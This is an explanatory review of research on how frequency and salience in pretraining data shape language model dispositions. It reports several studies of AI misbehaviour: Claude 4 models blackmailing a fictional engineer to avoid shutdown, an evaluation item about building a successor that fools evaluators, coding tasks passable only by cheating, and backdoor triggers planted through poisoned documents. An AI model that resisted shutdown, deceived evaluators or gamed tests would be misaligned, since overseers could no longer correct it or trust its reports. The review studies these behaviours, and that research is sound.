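# Frequency and salience: how pretraining data shapes the dispositions of language models

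## What frequency, salience and disposition mean here

A large language model produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. It learns to do this from an enormous body of writing, much of it from the web. That writing includes many novels, film summaries and news stories about AI, as well as research papers on machines that deceive their makers. The trained model also has tendencies. For example, it may defer to users or contradict them, and admit a mistake or hide it. Researchers want to know how far such tendencies come from the writing, and which features of the writing matter.

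Suppose most stories about AI in the training text show it misbehaving. A model might learn to misbehave because these stories are common, or because they are so striking that a few of them outweigh a lot of duller text. The stories might also make no difference.

In tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) weighed three explanations in *Teaching Claude Why*: Anthropic's behavioural training had accidentally rewarded this, the behaviour had spilled over from training for other skills, or safety training had left a gap in which the model fell back on expectations from pretraining. They favour the third, and think those expectations most likely came from science fiction. In one test, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude. Extra training on stories about well-behaved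 AIs reduced the misbehaviour. The training result shows that stories can change the behaviour, but not that the original stories caused it. The tests also don't separate the effect of how many stories there were from the effect of how dramatic they were.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the general worry as a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a model learns from the web that powerful AI tends to be misaligned (at odds with what people intend) and then acts accordingly. Alexander Turner, a DeepMind researcher who studies the idea, said it was still "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

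How often stories portray AI as bad depends on what one counts. Stat Significant's *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*, a newsletter analysis of more than 24,000 film summaries, found that AI characters are villains about half the time, and have been for seventy years. *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) reports a much darker result from 824 works, with the fictional machines' decisions matching human judgement only 21.2% of the time. But the study used a language model to recall moments of ethical decision, which are where plots put their disasters, and its human-labelled test set has just 51 questions. A real model answering the same questions, with no written rules to guide it, matched human judgement 79.4% of the time. That model had been through safety training, so the gap does not show that the stories had no influence. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026)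 points out that, outside fiction, examples of actual chatbots in the training text overwhelmingly show them behaving well, while discussion of future superintelligent systems focuses on misalignment.

### How training works, and in what order

Training software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of one in a thousand gives a loss of about 6.9. The software then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the right token a little more probable. The learning rate sets the size of the adjustment. The procedure does not label passages as fiction, warning or advice.

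Developers run this procedure in stages. Pretraining is the long first stage, on general text. Midtraining is a shorter stage on selected text. Post-training turns the result, known as a base model, into an assistant, through example conversations and through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. *Olmo 3* (2025), which covers a model family with unusually open documentation, reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of midtraining, and another 50 or 100 billion to accustom the model to long documents. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) counts the long-document stage as midtraining and puts the family's post-training at 45 billion tokens, under 1% of the total. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that "midtraining" has no standard definition and uses it for any phase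 between pretraining and post-training, usually with more specialised data mixed into general text.

### Measuring a disposition

A disposition, often called a "propensity" in the research literature, is a tendency to act in a certain way across many situations. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally distinguishes capabilities, what a system can do, from propensities, what it tends to do. For example, a model that could allocate staff well but keeps giving the best jobs to men has a problem with its propensities (adapted from Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, 2026).

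The simplest measurement is a forced choice between two actions. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) wrote 4,174 such questions for *Alignment Pretraining*, an experiment that added synthetic stories about AI to training. In one, the model is designing its own successor. It can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals, or loyal to its own values while appearing to evaluators to follow the official specification. The score is the rate at which the model picks the misaligned option, averaged over eight versions of the prompt that vary the wording and swap the order of the answers. Tice and colleagues use the score to estimate what they call the alignment prior, which is the spread of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws on when a prompt asks it to act as a given character. Random guessing would score 50%, so the 45% scored by their ordinary base model might reflect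 a real mixture of tendencies or a small model that often cannot tell the options apart.

A second method compares the probabilities a model assigns to two texts instead of asking it for an answer. The researcher adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each text and sees which total is higher, sometimes dividing by length because additional tokens lower the total. *Hubble* (2025), a suite of models for studying memorization, does this with pairs of paraphrases, only one of which was in the training data. The same method can compare a sentence in which an AI accepts being switched off with one in which it resists. This log-probability preference suits base models, which may not follow instructions, but comparing fixed texts is quite different from what a deployed system does.

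The third method is to give the model a task and watch what it does. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) includes coding problems with impossible requirements, so the model can pass the tests only by cheating.

These methods can give very different results. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained models on documents about dispatchers of trading ships who follow a charter of rules, then on worked examples of the job. A model whose examples all fitted both the charter and plain profit-seeking followed the charter in 90% of the test cases where the two conflicted. A model trained with 2% of examples favouring profit followed it in 13%. In conversation, the two models answered questions on the charter about equally well and endorsed it about equally often, so a study that only asked questions would have found little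 difference between them.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues add that a single rate depends on the mix of situations in the test, and that it can confuse a tendency with a lack of skill. Their remedy treats the tendency as a hidden quantity θ and gives each test item a lower and an upper limit, *b*₁ and *b*₂, between which a model is likely to succeed:

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − *b*₁)) · σ(a(*b*₂ − θ))

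Here σ is the S-shaped logistic function, a sets how sharp the limits are, and A scales the peak to 1. For example, a model might choose between a certain $10, an even chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, and a model that is too cautious or too reckless can miss it. Estimates of θ from one benchmark predicted behaviour on others, as they should if θ measures a disposition. Tice, Baines and OpenAI all report plain rates or scores instead, so a change in any of their numbers is a change in behaviour on a particular set of prompts.

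### Two meanings of frequency

"Frequency" can mean share or exposure count. Share is the fraction of the training text that shows something. Exposure count is the number of times the model trains on a document, or on documents showing the same thing.

In a corpus of fixed size, exposure count and share of the data rise and fall together, but the same count is a smaller share of a larger corpus. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted 250 documents in the training data of models of different sizes, each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. At 1,680 tokens each, the documents came to 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the data for the model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for the one with 13 billion. Because the count was the same and the share differed by a factor of more than twenty, they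 could test which of the two governed the effect, and for the hidden trigger they planted, it was the count.

The share of a kind of text also depends on the denominator. The synthetic stories that Tice and colleagues added made up about 1% of all pretraining tokens, but roughly a tenth of the text about AI, since their loose filter for AI-related text flagged 9.3% of the original data. If a model's behaviour as an AI depends mainly on text about AI, the stories' share of that text matters more, and adding text about cookery would not change it.

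### Four meanings of salience, and a rival

"Salience" is a looser word still. It covers at least four properties that might give a document more effect than its share.

Surprise is how improbable a text is to the model before the model trains on it, and it can be computed exactly. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025) uses the probability of a single keyword, such as "vermilion" at the end of a passage claiming that people associate joy with that colour. The paper then reports two ratios of the keyword's probability after training on the passage to its probability before. The first uses the original passage as the prompt and measures memorization. The second averages over different prompts on the same theme, such as the colour of polluted water, and measures how far the word has spread. A disposition is closer to the second, since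 it has to show up in situations that the training text never described.

Vividness is how striking a text is to a human reader, through emotion, severity, detail or story form. There is no formula for it. It is also distinct from surprise. A page of shuffled words is very surprising but not vivid, while the scene in *2001: A Space Odyssey* where the computer HAL refuses to open the doors is vivid but quite predictable to a model trained on hundreds of retellings. Because people write more about memorable films, vivid stories also tend to have high exposure counts in naturally occurring text. Researchers who find a correlation with behaviour in such text therefore cannot tell from it whether vividness or exposure was responsible.

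Exact repetition means that the same text occurs more than once. *FictionalQA* (2025) calls the effect of repetition on memorization the most widely corroborated result in the memorization literature. Experimenters can hold surprise constant while varying repetition. Von Arx, Dieudonné and colleagues (2026) did this in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*. They sorted excerpts from old books into twelve groups, balanced by how predictable the excerpts were to one model, and then showed the groups to another model between 1 and 128 times.

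Late exposure means that the model sees a document near the end of training. Less text follows that could overwrite what the model learned from the document, but the document also tends to change the model's weights less. *ReMiT* (2026) describes the usual practice of lowering the learning rate almost to zero during midtraining, which makes late updates smaller. Documents added late also often make up a large share of the text in their training stage. Tice and colleagues, for example, added their stories in a final extra stage of a billion tokens, and the stories made up half of it.

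Relevance is a rival to all four. It is how closely a training document matches the situation in which someone later tests the model. If a lurid story about an AI blackmailing an engineer raises the rate of blackmail in a test about an AI and an engineer, the luridness may have had nothing to do with it. A flat, bureaucratic account of the same events is the obvious control. OpenAI found that the effect of stories about AI showed on questions close to the stories and faded in ordinary chat and in agentic tasks, as relevance would predict. (OpenAI also suggests that documents about misalignment might make the whole subject more "salient" to a model, which is a fifth sense of the word and a hard one to measure.)

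### A hundred copies or a hundred documents

A hundred copies of one story in which an AI lies can make up the same share of the training data as a hundred different stories in which an AI lies. They also have the same exposure count if we count by behaviour. If we count by document, the copies are one text seen a hundred times, while the different stories are a hundred texts seen once each. The model could memorise the exact wording of the copied story, whereas the different stories vary in wording but all show an AI lying.

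*Believe It or Not* (2025) studied false facts that researchers had trained into models. Making a corpus of 40,000 documents more varied barely improved results on direct questions about the false fact, but it greatly improved results on tests of whether the fact had spread into the model's wider knowledge. In a comparison with equal amounts of training, replacing 40,000 different documents with 2,000 repeated ones did not worsen results for plausible facts, but for one very implausible fact, a measure of belief fell from 80% to 50%. These results concern facts, and extending them to dispositions is a guess, though a reasonable one. The 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues count as different documents rather than repeats, because each had its own opening and its own string of gibberish. They shared only a trigger phrase and the pattern that followed it.

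### What each hypothesis predicts

Each property, if it were the whole explanation, would imply different effects for three changes to the training text. The first adds a large amount of unrelated text without changing the documents of interest. The second adds a single striking document. The third changes only the order of the documents.

| If the effect depends only on… | Diluting the corpus | Adding one striking document | Changing the order |
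|---|---|---|---|
| Share | Effect shrinks | Almost no change | No change |
| Exposure count | No change | No more change than one dull document would bring | No change |
| Surprise | No change, if the documents stay equally improbable to the model | Clear change, if the model gave the text a low probability | Change only if earlier text makes the documents more or less expected |
| Vividness | No change | Clear change, even if the text is predictable | No change |
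| Exact repetition | No change while the number of copies stays the same | No change from a single copy | No change |
| Late exposure | Effect shrinks only if the new text comes afterwards | Clear change only near the end of training | Effect grows as the documents move later |
| Relevance | No change | Change only if the document resembles the test | No change |

Dilution is a good test only of share, because the hypotheses in most of the other rows all predict that it has no effect. A finding that 250 documents work equally well in a small corpus and a large one is evidence against share, but it doesn't distinguish exposure count from surprise, because gibberish is also extremely surprising text. The kind of text added matters too. Adding stories about well-behaved AIs instead of unrelated text lowers the share of misbehaviour within writing about AI. A version of the share hypothesis that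 counts only such writing therefore predicts a weaker effect, while exposure count still predicts no change. Relevance needs a separate test that keeps the training text the same and makes the evaluation less and less similar to it.

If the stories have no influence, every cell in the table is "no change", but this is hard to establish. Each pretraining run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours on high-end GPUs, and the runs were too expensive to repeat with different random seeds. Without repeats, a small true effect would look much the same as ordinary variation between runs.

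## What next-word training predicts

The case for frequency starts from the training loss. Take a context *c*, meaning all the text before some position in a document. Let f(x | c) be the fraction of the time that token x comes next when *c* occurs in the training data, and let q(x | c) be the probability that the model gives to that token. The model's average loss in the context, or cross-entropy, is

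L(c) = −Σₓ f(x | c) log q(x | c)

Suppose only two continuations follow *c*, one with frequency f and the other with frequency 1 − f. If the model gives the first a probability of q, its average loss is −f log q − (1 − f) log(1 − q), and the slope with respect to q is −f/q + (1 − f)/(1 − q). The slope is zero only at q = f, and the loss rises on both sides. If the AI lies in 80% of the stories that open in a certain way, a model that gives the lie a probability of 80% has an average loss of 0.50. A probability of 50% raises the loss to 0.69, and a probability of 99% raises it to 0.93.

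With any number of continuations, the loss splits into two parts:

L(c) = H(f) + KL(f ‖ q)

H(f) is the entropy of the data, which is how unpredictable the text is even to a perfect predictor. KL(f ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the mismatch between the model and the data. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals f for every token. So the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the conditional frequencies. This also holds for whole continuations, because the probability of a longer passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

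### Frequency within a context

Imagine a corpus with 1,000 passages about AI, of two kinds:

| Kind of passage | Number | AI misbehaves in | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 900 | 720 | 80% |
| Assistant transcripts | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| All passages | 1,000 | 725 | 72.5% |

A model that could not tell fiction from transcripts would do best to assign misbehaviour a probability of 72.5% everywhere. Its average loss on predicting whether the AI misbehaves would be 0.588. A model that can tell them apart assigns 80% in fiction and 5% in transcripts, which lowers the loss to 0.470, so training favours it. Adding 8,100 more stories of the same kind would raise the overall rate of misbehaviour to 79%, but the best prediction for an assistant transcript would still be 5%.

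On this argument, the relevant number is the share of misbehaviour among passages that begin like the prompt, not its share of the whole corpus.

Most prompts of interest do not occur in the training text. For example, if a long prompt has an AI agent read a company's email and learn that the company will replace it, there is no conditional frequency for a model to match. The prompt has the format of an assistant transcript and the plot of a thriller. A model that treated it as an even mixture of the two would predict misbehaviour 42.5% of the time, but nothing in the derivation favours an even mixture over any other. Much of the disagreement about where dispositions come from is about how models generalise to such prompts, which the loss function doesn't determine.

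### How hard a surprising text can pull

The calculation so far describes where training would end up. The gradient shows what a single document does along the way, because it gives the direction and strength of each adjustment.

In its last step, a language model gives every token i in its vocabulary a score, the logit zᵢ, and turns the scores into probabilities with pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). If the correct token is y, the loss is −log p_y, which equals −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The derivative of the loss with respect to z_y is p_y − 1. This is negative, so training raises the correct token's logit, and the push is stronger when the model gave that token a lower probability.

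| Probability of the correct token | Loss | Gradient on its logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 11.51 | −0.99999 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | −0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | −0.1 |

Surprising tokens produce larger gradients, but the gradient on a token's logit never exceeds 1 in size. A token to which the model gave almost no probability produces a gradient ten times as large as one to which it gave 90%. Going from a one-in-ten token to a one-in-100,000 token multiplies the loss by five but the gradient by only 1.11.

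Surprising text pushes harder on a model's predictions, which is also part of how the model learns the frequencies. Suppose the model already gives the lie a probability of 80%, and 100 new passages contain 80 lies and 20 honest answers. Each lie pushes towards lying with strength 0.2, for a total of 16. Each honest answer pushes the other way with strength 0.8, which also totals 16, so the pushes cancel and the model stays at 80%. If rare passages pushed no harder than common ones, the model would come to predict a lie every time.

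A very improbable token also needs a larger increase in its logit to become likely. Raising a token's logit by 1, with the others fixed, multiplies its odds by about 2.7. This raises a probability of 0.1 to 0.23, but a probability of 0.00001 only to 0.00003. To reach a probability of 0.5, the logit must rise by 2.2 in the first case and 11.5 in the second.

The bound applies to logits, but training changes parameters. How far a parameter moves also depends on how strongly it affects the logits, which varies from text to text. A document with a thousand improbable tokens also produces a thousand nearly maximal gradients on the logits, and their effects may reinforce one another. Developers commonly cap the total size of an update, and the learning rate shrinks it further late in training. Surprise alone therefore cannot give one document unlimited effect, but experiments are needed to measure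 how large the effect is.

### Small models and short training

The result about conditional frequencies also assumes that the model has enough capacity to represent all of them and enough training to learn them, but real models have too little of both.

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined 1,418 copies of language models, saved at various points in training and ranging from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They compared the probability each model gave to words in natural sentences with simple counts from its training corpus. The simplest count was a word's overall frequency. The others gave its frequency after the previous word, the previous two words, and so on up to four. Early in training, the models' predictions followed overall frequency. The correlations with counts based on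 longer contexts then peaked in turn, while those based on shorter contexts became less correlated with the predictions. This decline was greater in larger models. Michaelov and his co-authors suggest that small models may lack the capacity to move as far from the simple counts.

Applying this to dispositions is speculative, because distinguishing a novel from an assistant transcript is very different from using a context of four words. If it does apply, a small or briefly trained model's prediction would be closer to 72.5% than a large model's, even when the prompt is clearly an assistant transcript. Experiments on small models would then overstate the influence of the corpus as a whole.

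This is worse when the context is rare. In the corpus of 1,000 passages, telling fiction from transcripts lowers the average loss by 0.118. With 9,000 stories and the same 100 transcripts, it lowers the loss by only 0.015. The best prediction for a transcript is still 5%, but a model with limited capacity gains much less from learning the distinction, so share of the whole corpus can still affect its predictions.

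### Characters as part of the context

A model can lower its loss by working out who is speaking. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) defines a persona as the hidden characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. A model that infers these from the first half of a text can predict the second half better.

Several writers propose that a base model holds many characters and that the prompt selects among them. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, trace the idea to the "simulators" framework of the pseudonymous writer janus (2022) and of Shanahan and colleagues (2023), in which the characters are fleeting products of role-play. They contrast it with a newer view, held by the blogger nostalgebraist among others, that gives much more importance to the helpful assistant character shaped by post-training.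 *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tests whether this character corresponds to a direction in the model's activations.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the fullest statement of the newer view, though the three Anthropic researchers say the idea is not original to them. In the formal version of this view, pretraining teaches a language model a probability distribution over characters. Each post-training example is then evidence about which of them "the Assistant" is. Characters likely to give the trained answer become more probable, and the others become less so. The result is still a distribution, so the prompt can shift it again in every conversation.

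*R²A* (2026) writes a similar account as an integral. For a finite list of characters k, a prompt x and a response y, it becomes

P(y | x) = Σₖ P(k | x) · P(y | x, k)

The first factor is the chance that the prompt calls up a given character, and the second is the chance that this character would give the response. By Bayes' rule, the first factor depends on how common the character is and how typical the prompt is of that character.

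Suppose a careful assistant speaks in 95% of the relevant training passages and a rogue AI speaks in the other 5%. A polite tone appears in 90% of the assistant's passages and 60% of the rogue's. A mention of a secret goal appears in 0.01% of the assistant's passages and 1% of the rogue's. Assume that within each character's passages, the two cues occur independently.

If a prompt has only the polite tone, the odds of the rogue are (5/95) × (60/90), or about 0.035, a probability of 3%. If it also mentions a secret goal, the odds rise a hundredfold to 3.5, a probability of 78%. If the rogue misbehaves 90% of the time and the assistant 1%, mentioning the goal raises the predicted rate of misbehaviour from 4% to 70%.

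The secret goal appears in only about one passage in 1,700, while the polite tone appears in nearly nine out of ten. The goal still outweighs the tone because it is a hundred times as frequent in one character's text as in the other's. From outside, this would look like a salience effect, since the goal is dramatic and the tone is dull. But the calculation uses only frequencies, so a dull serial number with the same ratio would work equally well.

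Something like this may have happened when Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 the opening of a private thought about not revealing its secret goal. The model completed it with "making paperclips", the stock example of a misaligned goal in writing about AI. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this particular goal, and this seems right. But the prompt presupposed a secret goal, so the example is evidence of where the model's answer came from, and only weak evidence of how often it would behave this way unprompted.

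Their main evidence concerns training. For instance, fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can lead it to express a desire to harm people. On their account, the code is evidence that its author is malicious, or perhaps sarcastic, and the model becomes more like such an author in other conversations. If the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the same code no longer has this broader effect. Their account explains this well, because code written on request is poor evidence of bad character.

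One commenter on *the persona selection model* objected that it would have explained the opposite result just as well. Careless programmers far outnumber malicious ones, the commenter argued, so insecure code should suggest a careless author, and people would have taken it as confirmation if the fine-tuned model had stayed harmless. Someone replied that the code looks worse than careless, and that malice remains rare even after fine-tuning, so the theory needs to explain only an increase over the original model.

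The reply is right about the direction of the effect. If one programmer in a thousand is malicious, and malicious programmers are twenty times as likely as others to write such code, one sample raises the probability of malice from 0.1% to about 2%. But the fine-tuning uses many samples, and the account gives no rule for how much their evidence should add up. The commenter also asked for surprising predictions made in advance, which seems a fair request that deserves more than a rebuttal.

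### Learning from descriptions

Language models sometimes adopt behavior that their training text only describes. A strict count of frequencies would not predict this. An essay claiming that AI assistants deceive their users contains no example of an assistant doing so, so it would add to the frequencies for essays but not to those for assistant transcripts.

Researchers call this out-of-context learning, or out-of-context reasoning. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) credits Berglund and colleagues (2023) with the term and defines it as recalling facts from training that are not in the prompt. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, defines it more strictly: the model must reach a conclusion that takes real reasoning, without writing any of it out. One test is to ask the model who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the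 year Taylor Swift was born, and have it answer without showing any steps. The model has to recall that she was born in 1989 and then that Camilo José Cela won that year.

Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German, but on no examples of Pangolin doing so. Marks and colleagues recount that the model replied in German when told to respond as Pangolin. A model can also do the reverse and infer a general rule from examples. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on pairs of numbers linked by an unstated function such as 3x + 2. The model could then write the function in Python and invert it.

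The character account offers a reason for the Pangolin result. Descriptions and demonstrations are both evidence about what a character is like, so both should affect how the model plays it. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction in *Behavioral Couplings*. They invented three characters with two traits each. One, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. For each character they generated 1,000 documents, including encyclopedia articles and stories, mixed them with ordinary web text, and trained two models on the mixture by next-token prediction.

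After this training, the second trait appeared in 0% of test answers. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only the first trait, such as the rubber-duck style. The second trait then appeared in 23% to 93% of answers, depending on the character and the model. Models that had the same fine-tuning but weren't trained on the documents never showed it.

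The effect depended on which trait was used as the cue. Quanquer, another of the characters, is interested in quantum mechanics and aims to conquer humanity. Fine-tuning a model on an interest in chemistry instead brought out the wish for conquest in 10% of answers, and an interest in AI brought it out in none. Across all three characters, similar but incorrect traits produced the second trait at most 10% of the time, compared with 49% to 93% for the correct first trait in the same model. Asking for the first trait in a prompt, instead of fine-tuning on it, brought out the second in 45% to 56% of answers.

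The tests are small, with ten questions per trait and ten answers to each, and the characters are cartoonish. Even so, this is close to what the commenter wanted. It also shows a problem with measuring dispositions by default behaviour, because a researcher who tested the models right after training on the documents would have concluded that a thousand descriptions had no effect.

Frequency counts should therefore include texts about how assistants behave, since these may matter as well as transcripts of them behaving. A link can also be spread across several texts. Hahm and colleagues added documents about a new character who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. Fine-tuning on the rubber-duck style then produced whisky recommendations in 64% of answers, though no document mentioned the style and whisky together.

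In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that models link concepts from training even when they have no causal connection, and that this same process produces both correct and false inferences. A model could therefore pick up a tendency from text that nobody would recognise as evidence for it.

### Where the character account may fail

Some behaviour of post-trained assistants doesn't look like prediction. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message announcing a coin flip, in which heads would lead to a harmless dice problem and tails to a script for poisoning a city's water. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many variants of the test, the base model typically gave each outcome about an even chance, as a good predictor should. The post-trained model was writing the user's words,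 so playing the Assistant faithfully doesn't explain its preference. One suggestion is that the Assistant's traits leak into everything else the model writes. If so, post-training does more than choose among characters, and pretraining frequencies constrain the result less.

Post-training might also teach a model when to switch characters. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops at 2020, and developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a lying Alice, or to play Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case the system deceives its users although neither character lies, and counting liars in the training text would not predict the deception. Marks and colleagues, who give this example, leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour its character explains, and say that more reinforcement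 learning could make the character a weaker explanation.

Another difficulty is that the same training examples can have different effects depending on which layers they change. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) fine-tuned models on unsafe behaviour, letting only three consecutive layers change. The behaviour spread further to unfamiliar prompts when those layers were early ones than when they were later ones, even when unsafe answers to familiar prompts had risen by the same amount. If training examples worked purely as evidence about a character, the choice of layers shouldn't matter.

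Frequency in the right context may not be enough either. Minder and colleagues inserted short first-person reflections, written to fit a list of values, into about a tenth of their pretraining documents. Each reflection followed the marker that later introduces the assistant's replies, so the desired character appeared often in the context that would matter. The models were better aligned on several tests, but the benefit shrank when the post-training answers did not match that character. OpenAI likewise found that the effects of documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear after post-training for reasoning. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If training selected a whole character at once, one would expect broader changes.

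The account's prediction about frequency also has yet to be tested directly. A commenter on *the persona selection model* suggested training a model on documents about two assistants, John, who likes the beach and football, and Sam, who likes the beach and basketball, then fine-tuning it to like the beach and seeing which sport it prefers as the ratio of documents changes. If every document counts equally and the beach is equally typical of both, three times as many documents about John should give odds of three to one for football. Making Sam's documents more vivid without changing their number would then show whether vividness shifts the odds.

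## Studies that compare counts in the data with behaviour

If a model's predictions match the frequencies in its training text, a researcher should be able to forecast what the model will do by counting something in that text. This is easiest to test with facts. A fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" contains two names to search for and has one right answer. Deception is harder to study this way because it has no such names and no single right answer.

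### Counting facts

The usual measure is co-occurrence, the number of documents or sentences that contain both names in a fact. Kandpal and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023) that it correlates strongly with accuracy on factual questions. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that a similar relationship holds across languages, appearing early in training and then strengthening.

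Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, worked out the shape of the curve. They trained eight small models on about five billion tokens of Wikipedia and counted the sentences that named both halves of each fact. The models then had to pick the right answer from a list. They were right 79% to 89% of the time on facts with at least 1,024 matching sentences, and 26% to 33% of the time on the rest. The researchers fitted this formula to the results:

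F(x) = 1 − (L₀ + x₀ / (1 + x)^α)

Here x is the number of matching sentences and F(x) is the chance of a right answer. L₀ is an error rate that no amount of text removes, x₀ sets the starting point, and α measures how much a model gains from more sentences. The fit put L₀ at 0 and x₀ at 0.88. For the model with the highest α, 0.12, the curve gives a 34% chance of a right answer after ten sentences, 49% after a hundred and 62% after a thousand. (It is too low for the commonest facts, on which that model scored 85%.)

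The curve also gives a 12% chance of a correct answer when there are no matching sentences. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) report in *Under the Influence* that the questions offer 32 possible answers on average, so a blind guess would succeed about 3% of the time. Some of the difference probably comes from missed matches, since the search could not catch a sentence that refers to a person only as "she". But a model can also make an educated guess. For example, one of the facts that Christoph and colleagues use as an illustration is that Boeing Commercial Airplanes makes the Boeing 747, and a model could guess this from the word "Boeing" in both names.

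The curve alone cannot separate the effect of exposure count from that of share. But Christoph and colleagues also tested their models at 42 points during training, each time counting only the matching sentences in the text used so far. For the rarer facts, accuracy at a given count settled fairly early and then changed little, even though that count made up a shrinking share of the text. This suggests that count matters more than share, but the evidence is weak because the set of facts with a given count also kept changing.

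### Taking the facts out

Well-known facts differ from obscure ones in many ways besides how often the names in them appear together. To find out whether co-occurrence itself affects a model's behaviour, researchers have to change it in the training data and train the model again.

Kandpal and colleagues deleted every document that paired the relevant names for a set of questions, about 30% of the corpus, and trained a new model from scratch. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, point out that large deletions also change word frequencies and the mix of topics. Their method is more precise. They took saved copies of two Olmo 2 models from early in training, changed some of the documents that came next, and repeated that stretch of training. They then tested the retrained models on facts that the original models had learned during that stretch.

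Replacing the documents that contained both names, between 0.5% and 4.7% of the total, lowered accuracy on those facts, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score for always giving the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either name eliminated the learning, although this meant replacing 17% to 44% of the documents. Accuracy on other facts barely changed, so the damage was specific to the targeted facts. Moving documents that contained both names earlier in training also sped up learning.

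Co-occurrence is therefore a cause of learning, but not the only one. The experiment probably understates the effect of co-occurrence, because the saved copies of the model had already been trained on a good deal of text in which the same names may have appeared together. The measure is also crude, because only a fraction of the matching documents contained enough information to answer the question.

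Exam-style questions often have no pair of names to look for, so Nadkarni and colleagues used search engines to find relevant documents. On a set of science questions, replacing the top results of a keyword search cut the smaller model's accuracy from 90% to 48%, while replacing the top results of a neural search cut it only to 59%. The estimate of how much the relevant text matters therefore depends on the search method.

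*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) removes facts from Persian text to test whether a model can carry them over from English. As a control, it removes Persian sentences at random but keeps every sentence that names the subjects and objects under test. Comparing the two shows how much of the effect comes from losing the facts rather than from having less text.

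Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, went further and replaced names throughout the corpus with tags such as "PERSON184". A model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on ordinary text answered 35% of a set of simple factual questions from memory, while a matching model trained on the anonymized text answered 4%. The gap is weaker evidence than it appears, because the second model's test questions also had tags in place of names, which made them impossible to answer.

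Their other result is more relevant to dispositions. When both models had a search tool, the twin used it on 56% of the questions in one test, compared with 41% for the ordinary model, and gave unsupported answers 13% of the time instead of 22%. Some of this may again be due to the tags, which leave a model little to remember. Still, the twin seems to have become more inclined to look things up without any new text about doing so. A count of passages in which someone checks a source would have been the same for both corpora.

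### Counting words

Counts also predict much of how models behave on individual words. In the study by Michaelov and colleagues described in the previous section, three simple measures explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities that the models gave to words: a word's overall frequency, its frequency after the preceding words, and its similarity in meaning to the context. The team trained 18 of the models, using three quite different architectures with six random starting points each, and saved 1,314 copies during training. After the first 80 steps, the 18 models' predictions correlated with one another at 0.93 or more, whatever the architecture or starting point.

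Salience can therefore explain very little, at least for ordinary words in ordinary sentences. But the researchers excluded test sentences that a classifier rated as more than 10% likely to be toxic, so the test provides little evidence about lurid text. The remaining 2% could also matter, because a story in which an AI lies may differ by only a few words from one in which it tells the truth.

Studies that compare counts in the data with behaviour are correlational. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports controlled experiments on a narrower skill, comparing entities. Changing the mix of pretraining data changed which of three phases of learning appeared, and when.

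### When counts predict poorly

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, asked whether models are harder to correct on subjects that appear often in their training data. They gave Llama 3.3 trivia questions and up to ten attempts at each, with feedback after every wrong answer. They found no consistent relationship between accuracy and the popularity of the people and things in the question and answer.

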